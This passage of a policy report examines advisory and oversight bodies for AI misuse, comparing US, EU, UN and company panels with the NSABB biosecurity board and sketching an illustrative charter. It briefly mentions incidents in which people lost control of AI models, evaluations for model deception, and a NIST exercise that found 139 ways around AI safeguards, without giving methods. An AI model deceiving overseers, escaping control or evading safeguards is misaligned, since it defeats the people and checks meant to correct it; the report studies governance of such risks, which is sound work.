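Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that under its charter the task force will review the risks of AI and how the government now learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents. It will then recommend how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. The charter covers misuse along with much else, and officials said that industry would remain the main manager of risk.

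The task force's members include the vice president, JD Vance, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science council, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants. Whether FACA applies could depend on the distinction between participants and members. The task force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This consultation is closer to NIH's listening sessions on laboratory safety than to an advisory board.

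A task force of this rank can get decisions made in a way that no advisory board can, but this one is temporary. The White House has not yet decided whether to extend it beyond 120 days or pass its functions to an agency.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Five days before the task force, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

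Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the outside assessor.

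Misuse is therefore close to the centre of the accord, and an auditor with access to a company's systems could learn far more than NAIAC could. But the auditor checks only whether the company's controls work as the company intends. It reports to the company's directors and does not advise the government on what the controls ought to achieve. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The signatories will instead meet regularly to agree on standards.

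Six competing companies will write the standards for their own audits, an approach Trump called "self-policing". The original proposal for the NSABB was based on the same idea, but the NSABB at least answers to the government.

The accord now at least has deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The first audits will show the accord's value better than its text does, if outsiders learn what the auditors found.

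### The European panel that can raise an alarm

The EU's AI Act requires a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 people to the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms and advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

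The panel's most unusual power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may be dangerous. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or if a model seems to meet the law's test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert lets the Commission demand information from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes.

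The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Any members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative, and a simple majority of the panel, 31 people if all 60 seats are full, must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it acts, three panel members advise on the measures. The NSABB has no comparable power.

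The rule has some weak points. The AI Office can ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until it has a complete alert. It may also close an alert without acting. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative may not be paid. 31 votes is also a high threshold for a warning that may be urgent and may rest on incomplete evidence, although a lower one would make it easier for a small group to trigger action against a company.

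Developers often hold good evidence about their models. If a third of the panel agrees, the member leading a task may ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request unnecessary, disproportionate or insecure. Only the members working on the task see the documents. This limits the information hazard, but most of the panel may then vote on an alert without having read them.

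The rules protect independence better than the American ones. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The grounds for dismissal concern matters such as independence and confidentiality, whereas the secretary of commerce can remove NAIAC's members at will. But all 60 members' terms end together, so a future Commission could replace the whole panel in 2028.

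The Commission looked for expertise in several areas, including misuse, offensive cyber capabilities, risk assessment and the measurement of computing power. At least two panel members, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, specialise in biosecurity. The panel would have grounds to issue an alert about a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it has no standing duty to report on misuse in particular.

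The panel was slow to start. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, before gaining full powers of investigation. But the Commission did not appoint the members until ten months into that year. It has been able to back an alert with fines and corrective orders only since 2 August 2026.

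The panel's first known emergency work was a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission, it covered incidents in which people lost control of AI models, how well humans can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission mentions no alert on its page, which was updated on 5 November. The panel can therefore convene between routine tasks, but it met more than two months after the Hugging Face incident became public.

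### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. UN secretary-general António Guterres said they came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

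The panel assesses existing research and does not tell governments what to do. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires a policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" annual report, and lets the panel add shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. The panel's work excludes military uses of AI, so it can study how criminals might use a model to attack a hospital, but not a state's military use of the same model.

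The panel has worked quickly, first meeting on 3 March 2026, gathering in person in Madrid in April and launching a preliminary report on 1 July. A fuller report will follow in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* summarises the preliminary report's passages on misuse: criminals have already used AI to help with cyberattacks, and advanced systems may let novices carry out fraud and disinformation they could not have managed alone.

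The panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face incident, appeared on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) concludes that stopping this incident did not ensure control over more capable agents. The panel chose the subject itself and published within about two months. Like the EU panel's special meeting, though, the brief dealt with loss of control, not deliberate misuse.

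UN staff support the panel but do not direct its science or approve its findings. Funding is a greater risk to the panel's independence, because it could come to depend on donors with an interest in its conclusions. The General Assembly told the secretary-general to provide the staff from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose.

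A dispute about funders has already begun. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests at nomination and throughout their terms, but it does not bar everyone with a conflict. Some overlap is probably hard to avoid because a few companies and foundations pay for much of the field's research. Disclosure helps readers judge the panel's findings, but the EU's ban on working for AI providers is a stronger safeguard.

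The United States objects to the panel on different grounds. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments, and criticised the selection of members as opaque. Her first objection overstates the panel's power, because the panel has no authority over any country. American opposition could still hurt the panel, because the companies with the most useful evidence on misuse are mostly American.

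*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for developing countries, warns that scientific panels lose authority if they fail to balance credibility with political support. The UN panel's political support will be tested by a review in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel's mandate.

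### The International AI Safety Report

An older international group has covered misuse more fully. After the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned a scientific report from a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated a panel to advise the writers. The group published an interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between.

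The full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* devote a major part to malicious use, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud and manipulation. Like the UN panel, the report reviews evidence without recommending particular policies. Nobody can ask its writers to judge an unpublished finding or an individual model, and it depends on continued government support, not on a treaty or statute.

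Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. His presence on all three helps each group build on the others' work. It also makes them less independent than they look, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

### Company councils

An advisory body can fail quickly when its sponsor has not settled who should belong to it, as Google's outside ethics council did. The company announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, saying it could not work as the company had wanted.

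Later councils at AI developers have had narrower subjects, which may make their membership less contentious. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a council on national security and the public sector, whose members include former senators and senior defence and intelligence officials. It advises mainly on how the United States and its allies can use AI. In October 2025 OpenAI named eight specialists to a council on well-being, which advises on how the company's products affect users' mental health.

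Neither council has misuse as its main subject. A company can consult such a group about an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, and can do so faster than any public board could respond. It can also choose the members, set the questions and keep the answers to itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more authority over model releases, but it consists of company directors, not outside advisers.

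### What Congress might add

The main proposals in Congress would create regulators rather than advisory bodies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce, arrange for evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

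The proposals differ in how reviewers would work. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would give the reviewers a steady caseload. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a problem long before release. These evaluators would be much better informed than NAIAC's members, but they would work for the regulator, so it would still have to decide where to get independent advice on its own rules.

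### Who has a mandate on misuse?

No major AI advisory body has a continuing mandate specifically on misuse. The EU panel comes closest, because misuse falls within its expertise and it can force the AI Office to consider a warning. In the narrower field of chemical weapons, the OPCW's scientific board can follow up its temporary working group's advice on AI. The American bodies with the clearest interest in attacks that use AI have ended, consist of officials or are due to finish their work within months.

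| Body | Who sits on it | Is misuse in its mandate? | Meetings and main work | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Outside experts and executives | Partly, as a security threat | Final report, March 2021 | Ended October 2021, as planned |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Outside experts | Only under safety and security | At least two meetings a year required; voted on ten priorities, January 2025 | Chartered to September 2028; apparently dormant |
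| Homeland Security AI board | Executives, academics and public officials | Yes, for critical infrastructure | Infrastructure framework, November 2024 | Ended January 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Officials and private specialists | Cyberattacks, not AI specifically | Three reports, 2022 to 2024 | Ended January 2025, during an inquiry |
| White House group on AI and biology | Officials | Implied; told to monitor advances | No findings publicly known | Ordered July 2026 |
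| Super Intelligence Force | Officials, with outside participants | Within a broad review of risks | Report due about 1 February 2027 | Active; temporary unless extended |
| EU scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Yes, among other risks | Special meeting, 9 October 2026 | Active; terms end in 2028 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving personally | Yes, outside the military domain | Preliminary report, July 2026; first brief, September 2026 | Active; mandate open to review from September 2027 |
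| International AI Safety Report group | Independent writers and nominated advisers | Yes, as a major part of each full report | Full reports, January 2025 and February 2026 | No permanent legal basis |
| Google's ethics council | Outside experts | General ethics | Never met | Dissolved April 2019 |
| Anthropic's national security council | Former officials and other specialists | Not its main subject | Advises the company | Announced August 2025; no closure known |
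| OpenAI's well-being council | Outside specialists | No | Advises the company | Announced October 2025; no closure known |

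## Which parts of the biosecurity model fit the misuse of frontier AI?

A board on AI misuse could usefully copy two of the NSABB's jobs: defining which work is dangerous and reading secret material. The NSABB's way of handling individual cases fits AI much less well. Its members judged fixed manuscripts over weeks or months, and the government had paid for the most disputed research. A frontier AI model has a vast range of uses, its developer may replace it within months, and private investors pay for most of the work. The government asked the NSABB to consider part of this problem in 2024, and the board has not published an answer.

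### The charge of November 2024

The charge covers computer-based research, biological datasets and computational models, including the AI tools biologists use to design molecules. Officials were most concerned about information or models that could directly enable someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or a new agent or toxin that seriously threatens public health. NIH asked the board for ways to identify and reduce these risks while preserving as much of the research's benefit as possible.

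Some of the board's tasks were familiar, such as weighing the risks of publishing computational research, educating scientists about misuse and advising on how to share datasets. Others concerned the business of AI companies. The board was to consider how to test whether AI models can help with specific dual-use tasks in biology, and how readily they do so. It was also to consider safeguards on models already in use, including "Know Your Customer" checks on users, and how to match the safeguards to the risk. Its charge also covered decisions about releasing models, including the option of "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy.

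NIH did not ask the board to examine any particular model. It also limited the charge to the life sciences, so most cyberattacks and fraud fall outside it.

The NSABB was an odd choice for the parts about AI companies. Its charter suggests 21 fields for members, including plant health and food production, but not AI or computing. The HHS secretary may choose members from other fields, but none of the five remaining voting members appears, from their job titles, to work mainly on AI.

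The NSABB's agenda for its meeting of 21 November 2024 lists the speakers but does not record what they said. Shankar Sundaram, the White House's senior director for global health security and biodefense, was scheduled to open the meeting with Laina Bush of HHS. Sundaram had also been scheduled to explain the government's request to the National Academies' committee on AI and biosecurity on 21 June 2024, according to an agenda reproduced in the Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

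The two requests overlapped heavily. The National Academies were to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how to reduce those risks, and whether training AI on the government's own pathogen data raised security concerns. In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a new part of the standards agency NIST, had also published a notice on the subject, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024).

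The companies have kept changing their own rules while the board's charge has gone unanswered. Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of its safety policy five weeks before the board met. The seventh revision since then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026.

### Judging a model instead of an experiment

The NSABB had a fixed set of methods and results to judge when it read the bird flu papers. But an AI model can help one person develop a vaccine and another defeat that vaccine, so the danger depends partly on who is asking and why.

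Even the developer may be unable to tell whether a user intends harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models that included five cases of work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The users in these cases were all working scientists. One wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the scientists "intended harm", CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports.

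Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, read the report before its release and was much more definite. He called the findings examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Readers cannot tell which of the two accounts is right, because Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries.

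A standing board could have compared the company's evidence with what intelligence agencies knew. The NSABB's design suits this work because an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sits with its members and the board can meet in private.

No board could do the same for every suspicious conversation. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity. A board could do more good by defining which model abilities need stronger safeguards, much as the NSABB defined which experiments need extra review.

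Developers currently define these thresholds themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for models that help people make novel chemical or biological weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August the company acknowledged that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold.

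Anthropic (2026) said in its policy log that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about, and it published a marked-up copy of the changes. It may be right, because a threshold that every new model crosses does not help identify the most dangerous ones. But a company has an interest in a threshold that its products have not reached. The NSABB's members also had interests, since some of them worked in the field under review, yet in 2023 they recommended a stricter threshold for it.

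### Months to review, days to decide

The NSABB spent about two months on the first bird flu papers, and the ITPRB will have 90 days for most projects. Decisions about AI can be much faster. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government forced its withdrawal three days later, according to *Five Things*, from the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026). Later that month, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. The newsletter complained that a government body was making "enforceable ad-hoc decisions", mostly on its own.

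A board that met three times a year could have advised on either release only if its members were on call. But it could have advised beforehand on what evidence would justify a withdrawal, so that officials had a public standard to apply when they had only days to decide.

Careful outside reviews also go out of date. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Mythos Preview. Even Anthropic's own reports lag behind its work. The one published in August covered events only up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

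A review keeps some of its value when a new model appears, because a weakness that reviewers find in how a company reasons about risk may also affect its next report. A test result for one model goes out of date sooner. Outside advisers therefore have more reason to examine a developer's methods and safeguards than to approve every update.

The speed of AI development also makes dormancy more harmful. After a two-year gap, advice on which safeguards AI models need could be obsolete, while advice on a virus may still be useful because its biology changes slowly compared with AI.

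### Who has the evidence and the expertise?

The NSABB could read the bird flu manuscripts because the government had funded the research and the scientists had written it up for publication. AI developers hold much of the evidence on misuse, including users' conversations, unreleased models and internal test results. Anthropic wrote in its September report that AI providers would keep gaining "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

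Outsiders see some of this evidence, but usually for a narrow purpose. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators who receive non-public information mostly test what a model can do and, increasingly, how it tends to behave, with a focus on deception and on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The paper identifies no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety and security culture, although that culture may determine whether anyone acts on a worrying result.

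Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A visitor could leak trade secrets or details of the security systems that protect a model, and supervising visitors takes employees' time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes precautions that other industries use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically and access only to the information needed for the job.

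A federal advisory board could adopt most of these precautions. The NSABB heard a classified briefing in 2012, and US law allows a committee to close a meeting to protect trade secrets. However, the public can ask to see the NSABB's records, subject to freedom of information exemptions. A company's lawyers might prefer a private reviewer who has signed a contract over a federal board whose files could become the subject of a lawsuit.

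Independent experts are harder to find for AI than for biosecurity. Many leading virologists depend on government grants, but they work at universities and institutes around the world. The people who best understand frontier models often work for a handful of developers and may own shares in them.

Many of the independent specialists also work with the companies. SecureBio, a research organisation that studies biological risks, has licensed its tests to several frontier developers and supplied data that they used to filter dangerous material out of model training. It also has a US government contract and takes part in one for the EU's AI Office, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). These relationships give its staff practical knowledge that few others have, so a rule against all commercial ties would exclude some of the people best qualified to serve.

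The NSABB handles conflicts of interest partly through recusal, where a member steps aside from a particular question. Under its charter, recused members do not count towards the quorum. This works on a board of 25, but if two of the current five members stepped aside, two of the remaining three could form a quorum.

### Control without research grants

The government's strongest means of controlling dual-use biology is research funding, which gave the NSABB's advice practical force. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private investment, so a threat to withhold research grants would have little effect on them.

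Officials have other ways to influence developers, as the events of June 2026 showed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, vets unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, according to an Axios report relayed by the partisan blog Freedom Bunker in *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026). Axios compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

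An advisory board could therefore have influence without a new law if the officials who exercise this informal power listened to it. But they might have little reason to consult a board that would open their decisions to challenge. Developers could also refuse to cooperate unless officials or customers gave them an incentive.

Some developers accept that the government should have a formal role. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic suggested that a government agency, with input from industry, review at least once a year which companies its rules should cover. That would give outside advisers a regular question to answer and give the companies a say in who has to follow the rules.

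### Releases that nobody can reverse

A developer can withhold a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, just as a journal can leave the methods out of a paper. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run and alter the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

By contrast, a company keeps some control over a model that stays on its servers. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because users reached it through the company. It can also change such a model's safeguards or close a user's account, so outside advice remains useful after launch.

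Advice on an open-weight model has to come before the weights are released. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how OpenAI sought such advice for its open-weight model gpt-oss by letting outsiders read early drafts of its risk assessment, which focused on whether someone could retrain the model to make it more dangerous. The outsiders criticised the assessment and recommended changes.

The NSABB's late involvement in the bird flu papers is therefore a poor example to follow for open-weight releases. By the time a developer has trained a model and promised to release it, competitors and customers may be expecting the release.

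### SecureBio reads an unredacted report

SecureBio's 2026 review of an unredacted Anthropic risk report shows how outsiders can examine secret evidence. Anthropic introduced these reports in February 2026 to set out how far its models pose catastrophic risks. It withheld an entire appendix from the public version of the first report, which includes sections on chemical and biological weapons. Withholding material can be sensible, but readers then cannot check whether the missing evidence supports the company's conclusion.

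SecureBio's published rules for its model assessments allow a developer to read a report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but not to remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds information hazards, and discloses whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. The public therefore gets a judgement from someone who has seen the evidence, and is told if the published reasons are incomplete.

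SecureBio discloses who paid for an assessment and does not accept payment that depends on the result. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other work. It promises to say publicly if it considers its access inadequate.

A parallel review shows that outsiders with this kind of access can be critical. Anthropic's February report argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research and development was very low. METR received non-public material about that section, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This was a criticism of Anthropic's argument, not a finding that the risk was high. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

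These reviews are closer to what frontier AI needs than an ordinary NSABB meeting is. The reviewers have relevant technical skills, see confidential material and publish their own conclusions. The main weakness is that the company largely controls when a review takes place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model meets the very high bar of being "highly capable" and the company also considers the report "significantly redacted".

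In April 2026 Anthropic gave up some of its control over outside reviews by authorising its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, to request them and approve the reviewers. But the trust had not requested a review of the August report by the time the report was published. That report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's biology safeguards, including 133 million conversations with contractors in which its bioweapons filters were off. Outside reviewers could have examined whether anyone had misused the models during the gap and whether the company had corrected the cause.

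A standing board with the legal power to request that review could have done so without waiting for the company or its trust. It could also have compared reports from several developers and checked later whether they had fixed the problems. A reviewer working for one company at a time may not be free to compare that company's secrets with a competitor's. The board would not need to repeat SecureBio's technical work, and could hire SecureBio or METR as a contractor.

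A board modeled on the NSABB could not start its own inquiries, so it would have had even less control over the review than Anthropic's trust did.

### Who decided what to disclose about cryptography?

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic discoveries that its researchers had made with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a cipher that protects data across the internet. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so there was little reason to keep them secret.

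Anthropic and OpenAI then separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that does protect the internet, and reported them to the US government. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. The next day *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any follow-up work to small teams in close contact with the NSA.

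In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact timeline. They did not announce a pause, and repeated the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

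Outsiders can confirm little of this themselves. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid, according to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His statement helps establish that the problem is real, but it doesn't show whether the companies and the NSA have chosen the right things to withhold.

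Each party has interests that could affect its judgement. The NSA protects American systems but also benefits from reading foreign communications. It once promoted a flawed random number generator that became part of a federal encryption standard and that NIST stopped recommending in 2014. This history helps explain why Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, suspects that AI will expose more secret weaknesses of the same kind. The companies say these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, which would make deliberate sabotage unlikely. But a pause could set the companies back against competitors, and publicising a discovery shows off their models.

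The NSABB took part in the decision on the bird flu papers, but no outside board is known to have taken part in the cryptography decision. The NSABB would have been the wrong board to ask about cryptography, and the National AI Advisory Committee appears dormant.

A board of cryptographers, security specialists and operators of important computer systems could have questioned both sides in private. It could have asked whether the fix was available widely enough to justify publishing more, which foreign governments needed a private warning, and how soon a rival might find the same weaknesses. If its members disagreed, they could have published the vote and a summary of the minority's reasons without describing the attack.

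They might still have recommended what the companies and the NSA did. Warning people to change their systems while withholding the methods is a reasonable first response, and waiting two months for a committee could have been reckless. A board would have been more useful in deciding how long the secrecy should last. The public statement sets no date for releasing the details, and the NSA and the companies could each find reasons to keep postponing their release.

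### Do institutes and auditors already do this work?

It is reasonable to question whether AI needs a standing board, because government institutes have technical staff who can test models, which part-time advisers cannot do at a few meetings a year. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Britain's institute had already tested an Anthropic model before its release. The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has also paid SecureBio for research on biology.

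Outside evaluators add a check on the companies, and the White House accord will require its signatories to hire auditors. Another board could slow their work, ask companies for the same documents again and expose dangerous details to more people. This objection to another board is persuasive for the testing of individual models.

The case for a board is stronger on questions that a test cannot settle. Mueller and Donoughe say it is an open question how a model's performance on biological tests translates into real-world risk. Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept before a release and whether the benefit to honest scientists justifies it. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own threshold, but usually has no mandate to decide whether the threshold was right.

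Institutes also answer to the officials above them. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. NIST never published the completed report. People familiar with the matter said officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST declined to comment. A former employee said such studies had been very difficult to release under President Biden too.

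If an advisory board had been discussing such findings, FACA's rules on open meetings would have made them harder to hide, though officials could still have closed the meeting or never called one. The NSABB has not answered its charge on AI, while SecureBio and METR have tested new models and published their findings in the meantime, which is a reason not to expect too much from a board.

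## How could a charter for an AI misuse board be written to last?

A charter would last longest if Congress wrote its main terms into law and required meetings to go ahead unless an official acted to stop them. But better drafting can't make the government take the board's advice or oblige a future Congress to keep funding the board.

### What others have proposed

The closest published proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. Five senior officials, including the director of the NSA, would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The board would develop ways to test which model abilities pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, and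 revisit them periodically. The bill leaves the number of meetings to the board's bylaws.

Other proposals have different purposes. Senator Edward Markey wants a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and near misses, with power to subpoena evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a British AI Security Board that could order a model shut down, with a separate Scientific Advisory Group to inform the board about new capabilities. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan commission like the one Congress set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a commission could help Congress agree on a law, but somebody else would have to advise on models released after it reported.

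### An illustrative charter

The charter below combines features of existing bodies and bills to show what the choices would look like together. Nobody has proposed it. It assumes a US board that Congress creates by statute and places in the Department of Commerce.

| Clause | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Question | Which abilities of frontier AI could substantially help people cause serious harm on purpose, what safeguards do they need, and when should a developer withhold a discovery? |
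| 2. Referrals | Federal agencies, committees of Congress and developers may refer questions. Any five members may open one themselves. |
| 3. Meetings | Four a year, on dates the board sets each January. If the federal officer does not call one, the chair may. |
| 4. Triggers | A duty panel of five meets within three days, and the full board within 21, when a developer reports that a model has reached a misuse threshold, when anyone reports serious misuse to the government, or when officials block a release or ask for a pause in research. |
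| 5. Members | Fifteen. The four party leaders in Congress appoint two each and the commerce secretary appoints seven. Terms last three years, five end each year, and members may renew once. Members stay until replaced. Removal requires a stated cause. A quorum is a majority of serving members, and at least six. |
| 6. Conflicts | Voting members may not work for a frontier developer or own its shares. They disclose other ties and step aside where necessary. |
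| 7. Access | Members may see classified and company material under secure conditions. Refusals to supply evidence go in the annual report. |
| 8. Support | Six staff and a separate line in the federal budget. |
| 9. Reply | The secretary answers each recommendation publicly within 60 days, or within two days if it is urgent. |
| 10. Review | No expiry date. GAO reviews the board every four years. |

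### The question, and who may raise it

The NSABB's charge on AI would exclude most cyberattacks, while the National AI Advisory Committee's remit is so broad that the committee has to divide its time between misuse and subjects such as national competitiveness. The charter's first clause covers all deliberate misuse and leaves out accidents. This keeps the board's attention on one problem, but the boundary is awkward because investigators may not know for weeks whether somebody ordered an attack. The board would need permission to examine an incident until that was clear.

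If members could open a question themselves, the board would not depend on its sponsor as the NSABB does, but the charter should set the number of votes carefully. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), a draft that would have put that board into law, allowed a two-thirds vote of the members to convene it. The board would have had up to 20 members, split almost evenly between officials and outsiders, so ten outsiders would have needed four officials to join them. Requiring five votes out of 15 would set a much lower threshold, the same one-third share of members that must support a request for company documents on the EU's scientific panel. However, a determined minority could then fill the agenda with its own cause.

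An agency could not give members this power by charter alone. Congress would have to make an exception to FACA, as it did for the federal pay committee.

### Meetings and automatic triggers

The charter's four meetings a year match the legal minimum for the advisory council on employee benefit plans and suit a field in which models change every few months. However, busy experts may stop coming if there is little to discuss, so each scheduled meeting needs enough work.

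*Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers file confidential disclosures with the government every quarter and report material changes within four business days. These disclosures would cover the automation of AI research, but a misuse board could use the same schedule for evidence about attempted attacks.

A trigger for convening the board works only if someone other than the sponsor sets it off. The DHS draft mentions meetings after a significant cyber incident, but lets the secretary decide whether a meeting is necessary. The FRONTIER Act comes closer. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 analysis from the Canary Institute. Those incidents include the theft of a model's weights, deception by a model and loss of control,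 so a board on misuse would also need its own definition. The analysis also identifies a gap in the act, which would require only the outside assessors of about five very large developers to refer a danger for emergency action, and would let the commerce secretary ignore the referral.

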